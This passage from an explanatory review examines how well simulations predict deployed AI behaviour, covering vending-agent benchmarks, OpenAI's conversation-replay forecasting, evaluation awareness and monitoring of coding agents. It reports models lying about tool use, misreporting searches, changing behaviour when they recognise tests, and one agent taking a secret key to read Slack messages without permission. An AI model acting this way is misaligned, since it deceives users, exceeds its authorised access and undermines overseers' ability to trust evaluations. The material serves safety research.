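None of these reports covers the same model running with the same tools in both settings over the same period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the first simulation, while its successor, Sonnet 3.7, ran the first office shop. The current leaders in simulation are much newer than either. The difference between a simulated profit and a real loss could therefore come from the model, the tools, the customers or luck.

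Luck alone could make a large difference to a shop's results. Each real shop is a single run, and five simulated runs of one model ranged from no sales to several thousand dollars. If real shops vary as much, one month in one office is weak evidence of the model's average profit.

The real customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters had been invited to do so. Workers in an ordinary office might be kinder to the agent but less interested in its products. Andon Labs was involved in all the real businesses described here, and it benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except marketing.

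A fairer comparison would have one model run several real vending businesses and simulated copies of them, with the same products, tools and starting money. Researchers could then check whether the simulation predicts the real businesses' weekly sales and which of them fail. Until someone does this, the dollar balances on the leaderboard are better treated as scores in the simulation than as estimates of real earnings.

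### A test of coherence

Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to test long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. Simple customers are an advantage here. Ordering drinks and filling a machine are easy, so an agent that does both for two months and then stops has probably lost track of the job. Customers who haggle and joke would make such a failure harder to interpret.

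Researchers can also repeat a simulated year from the same starting point, for about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol or $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Each attempt in a real shop would take a year.

The first paper's explanation of the breakdowns is less secure. Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory is not simply the cause, because the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. A full memory may therefore still cause the breakdowns, but the higher correlation doesn't prove it, since models that do less each day may reach both points later.

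The final balance is also an imperfect measure of coherence. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools steadily all year and also get good prices from suppliers. An agent could keep perfect records and still finish with a low balance because it bargains badly. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer test of vending agents, notes that final results alone do little to explain why agents succeed or fail. Developers could measure coherence more directly, both in simulation and in a real shop, by counting the days until sales stop, the orders an agent forgets and the times it contradicts its own notes.

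## Replaying real conversations to predict deployed behaviour

A company whose chatbot already has millions of users can test a new model on their real conversations, whereas Andon Labs had to invent customers for its simulated vending machine. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) presents OpenAI's method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply from each, and has an unreleased model write a new one. The share of new replies that contain a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

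The users' words are real, so the forecast doesn't depend on simulated users, who may be too polite or patient. But the method uses past conversations in place of future traffic, which assumes that people will have the same kinds of conversation with the new model as they had with the old one.

### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
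2. The new model, X, writes the next reply in a copy of the live system.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each behaviour and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues use X→Y to mean that model X replies in conversations taken from model Y. For example, 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers users who were talking to GPT-5.2. The rate of some behaviour in those replies, r(5.4→5.2), serves as an estimate of r(5.4), the rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

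Each simulation covers a single reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation may therefore miss failures that build up over several exchanges with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

They studied the "Thinking" versions of four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These versions reason at length before replying. The data comprised about 1.3 million conversations, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the other three. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were types of harmful content, such as hate and help with self-harm, and nine were types of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

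The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and software built on OpenAI's models. The main results are therefore more about ordinary chat than about agents carrying out tasks.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it missed half of all lies in both sets, the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was twice the measured one.

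### Which behaviours will become more common

The simplest thing to predict before a release is whether each behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them. These tests cover nine types of harmful content, giving 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

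The gap between the simulation's 92% and Challenging Prompts' 54% comes from five comparisons. Three of those concern extremist content, on which Challenging Prompts measured 0% unsafe replies from every model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine out of ten comparisons and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

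Most of the evidence is also retrospective. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two.

Whether a rate will rise or fall between two models is easier to predict than the rate itself, because errors that affect both simulated rates equally cancel out. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies in simulation and from 17.8 to 39.0 in deployment. The simulation underestimated both rates but correctly predicted the increase.

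### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs (20 behaviours in each of three releases). Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates, while using GPT-5.2's real rates unchanged as the forecast gives 0.87.

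Williams and colleagues had anticipated this rival. They preregistered the hypothesis, meaning that they recorded it publicly in advance, that their forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. To score a forecast p against K cases in N real replies, they used

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is larger when the forecast assigned a lower probability to the observed count. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so the data did not support the hypothesis.

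The table shows some of the rates behind this result, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

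The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas carrying over the old rate would have missed a threefold rise. But the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts about half as often as GPT-5.2, and it actually did so slightly more often. Common behaviours have the most effect on the average loss, and the simulation's advantage on lying about tools almost cancelled out its disadvantage on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, so the test does not show that the old rates are better either.

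Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It beat the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine steadier ones. But a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at least that factor for the first group, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in it. Before release, a developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts. It forecast eight rates that differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to the truth than the old rate for four of these and further away for the other four.

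A developer could combine the two sources by multiplying the old model's real rate by the relative change in the simulation. For hate, this gives 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real 39.0 than either the simulation's forecast or the old rate. Over the nine types of harmful content with published figures, the combined forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 1.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.65 for the old rates. Nine rates from one release are too few to establish the method, but trying it takes no extra work.

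The history of the preregistration also affects how much confidence the results deserve. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two mistakes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look worse as a forecast. Correcting both weakened the case for the team's own method. The simulation still predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as a confirmed prediction.

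The summaries omit the failed comparison. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports an advantage over the old rates only for large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but does not mention the old rates.

### The 21-fold miss

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something, was the least accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three.

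To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real traffic. This separates two sources of error:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The left side is the full error. The first bracket compares GPT-5.4's behaviour in a replay of its own conversations with its original behaviour in them, so any difference comes from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that works differently. In the second bracket, only the source of the conversations changes, so it measures the effect of context.

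A perfect environment would have left an error of at most about 2.5 times for any behaviour, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and say they have since fixed it.

An engineering fault is easier to repair than a wrong guess about future users, but the developer has to notice it first. GPT-5.4 had no traffic to check against before its release. The developer could instead run the same check on the old model, by comparing 5.2→5.2 with GPT-5.2's real rates, and distrust the forecast for any behaviour that the replay fails to reproduce. The full error alone can hide a fault because the two brackets can offset each other. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast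 will match the real rate by accident.

Calculator hacking was also the best example of the method finding something new. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run on a simulation of that release, would have found it in advance. Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They ran this test after the fact, on a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how the audit would do with a rare or subtle one.

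The audit found no new behaviour from GPT-5.4 in 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new behaviour occurred less than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the audited conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

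### Shifts in usage between releases

The context error was small because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and people used them in similar ways. A change in usage can still change a rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 0.6% of replies about homework and 0.2% of other replies. If homework makes up 30% of conversations in term time and 10% in the holidays, the overall rate falls from 0.32% to 0.24%.

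For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the real rate varied more between weeks of a single release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. They had taken prefixes from long periods to cover more situations, but now think that prefixes from the most recent weeks would have given better forecasts.

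Replaying old conversations is less useful for predicting how a model will use a new ability. If a new model can book flights and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no bookings, so however many were replayed, they would not show how often the new model books the wrong flight. Users may also trust a more capable model with riskier work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the predictions stay accurate after such a large change in capability.

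### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations may also make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 did recognise this in the vending simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines evaluation awareness to include both this recognition and a resulting change in behaviour. The two are better treated separately, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

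Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of evaluations in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. The ordinary evaluations included SWE-bench, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

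| Measure | Real traffic | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The replayed conversations were much closer to real traffic. The model classified 5.1% of them as tests, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The ordinary evaluations were recognisable mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests often came from people doing schoolwork or trying out what it could do.

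The 98.9% to 100% result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these evaluations when someone shows it the whole record and asks. It doesn't show that the model noticed while it was working, or that noticing changed how it acted.

The written reasoning is closer to what the model noticed at the time, but it is incomplete. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that all six open models studied had an internal pattern of activity that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The strength of the pattern hardly predicted which outputs mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. Artificially strengthening the pattern in four of the models made them mention being tested more often. A model may therefore distinguish tests from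 real use without writing anything about it.

Studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues also changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about deployed behaviour if the model can recognise the test, but nobody yet knows how much weaker.

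### Coding agents and simulated tools

Researchers can regenerate a chatbot's reply from text alone, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, and may take hundreds of steps in a single task. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

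Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. Another copy of GPT-5.4 made up what the tools would have returned. To keep its answers realistic, they gave it four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical command could get an identical result
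- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated version of the same turn and chose the one it thought was real. When the simulation had no extra help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time, so it could usually tell them apart. With all four kinds of help, the simulated version was chosen 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

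This is a large improvement, but it shows only that one model could not detect the difference. GPT-5.4 both judged the runs and simulated the tools, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both roles. A different judge might detect clues that GPT-5.4 misses. A more direct check is whether the simulation reproduces known behaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in simulation, its rates of misalignment were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The tasks all came from OpenAI staff and had a complete record of the code, so outside customers' work could be harder to simulate.

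OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

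A gap of 34 to 73 is too large to be due to chance, but the simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated version as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the difference from it may partly reflect Astra itself rather than the simulation. OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic, which is reassuring.

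OpenAI then left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out stated awareness of being tested as the explanation, but not the unstated awareness that Heidari and colleagues found in open models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from Apollo's own scenarios, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI treats the coding simulation as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

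Businesses can use simulated tools for more modest purposes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with made-up tool responses before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read them. Such faults show up even if the simulated customers are not very lifelike. Nubank then relies on live tests to decide what to deploy.

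### Failures too rare to appear

More replays give better estimates of common behaviours, but the rarest failures may never appear. If a failure occurs independently once in ten million replies, the probability of seeing it at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The simulation would contain no sign of the failure about nine times out of ten, but a service sending a billion replies a day would produce it 100 times a day.

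Finding no cases doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in N replies is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Zero cases in a million replies are therefore compatible with a rate of up to three in a million, 30 times the rate in the example. A developer would need about 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure at least once. OpenAI does not expect its current method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

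Grader errors also limit this method. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million replies will produce about ten false alarms, so someone has to read every flagged reply to find a real failure. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and every alert at that level has been a false alarm, except in deliberate tests of the monitor.

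Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous contexts more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose all the one-in-ten-million failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern computer security. The failure rate in those conversations is then one in 100,000, so a million replays of them would contain about ten failures. Dividing the rate for security conversations by 100 gives the overall rate. The method works only if the developer correctly guesses where the failures occur, and it can't help with failures that depend on a new ability.

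Rare agent failures matter in practice. For example, OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its agents exceeded their authorised limits. The company presents Deployment Simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing, which looks for the worst a model can do.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models with its own graders. The team published unfavourable results and corrected errors that had made its method look better, which makes the report more credible. But outsiders cannot see the conversations, so they cannot check the case counts or how well the sample represents ChatGPT's users.

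WildChat is a public substitute containing a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, the resulting forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

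The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, which is better than one might expect from conversations that are two or three years old, but some errors were much larger. Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. Most of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

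Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant.

The public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what this means, since Petri is meant to measure rare, serious failures and WildChat contains mostly everyday chat. Both rankings may reflect general quality. GPT-5.4 Thinking might also be too lenient towards other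 OpenAI models, and the study's second judge, o3, was also from OpenAI.

Anyone can repeat the replays with WildChat, but only the company that runs a model can compare the forecasts with its real traffic. The company could give the forecasts to an independent auditor before the release and let the auditor run the graders inside the company's systems afterwards, so that no private conversation would have to leave those systems.
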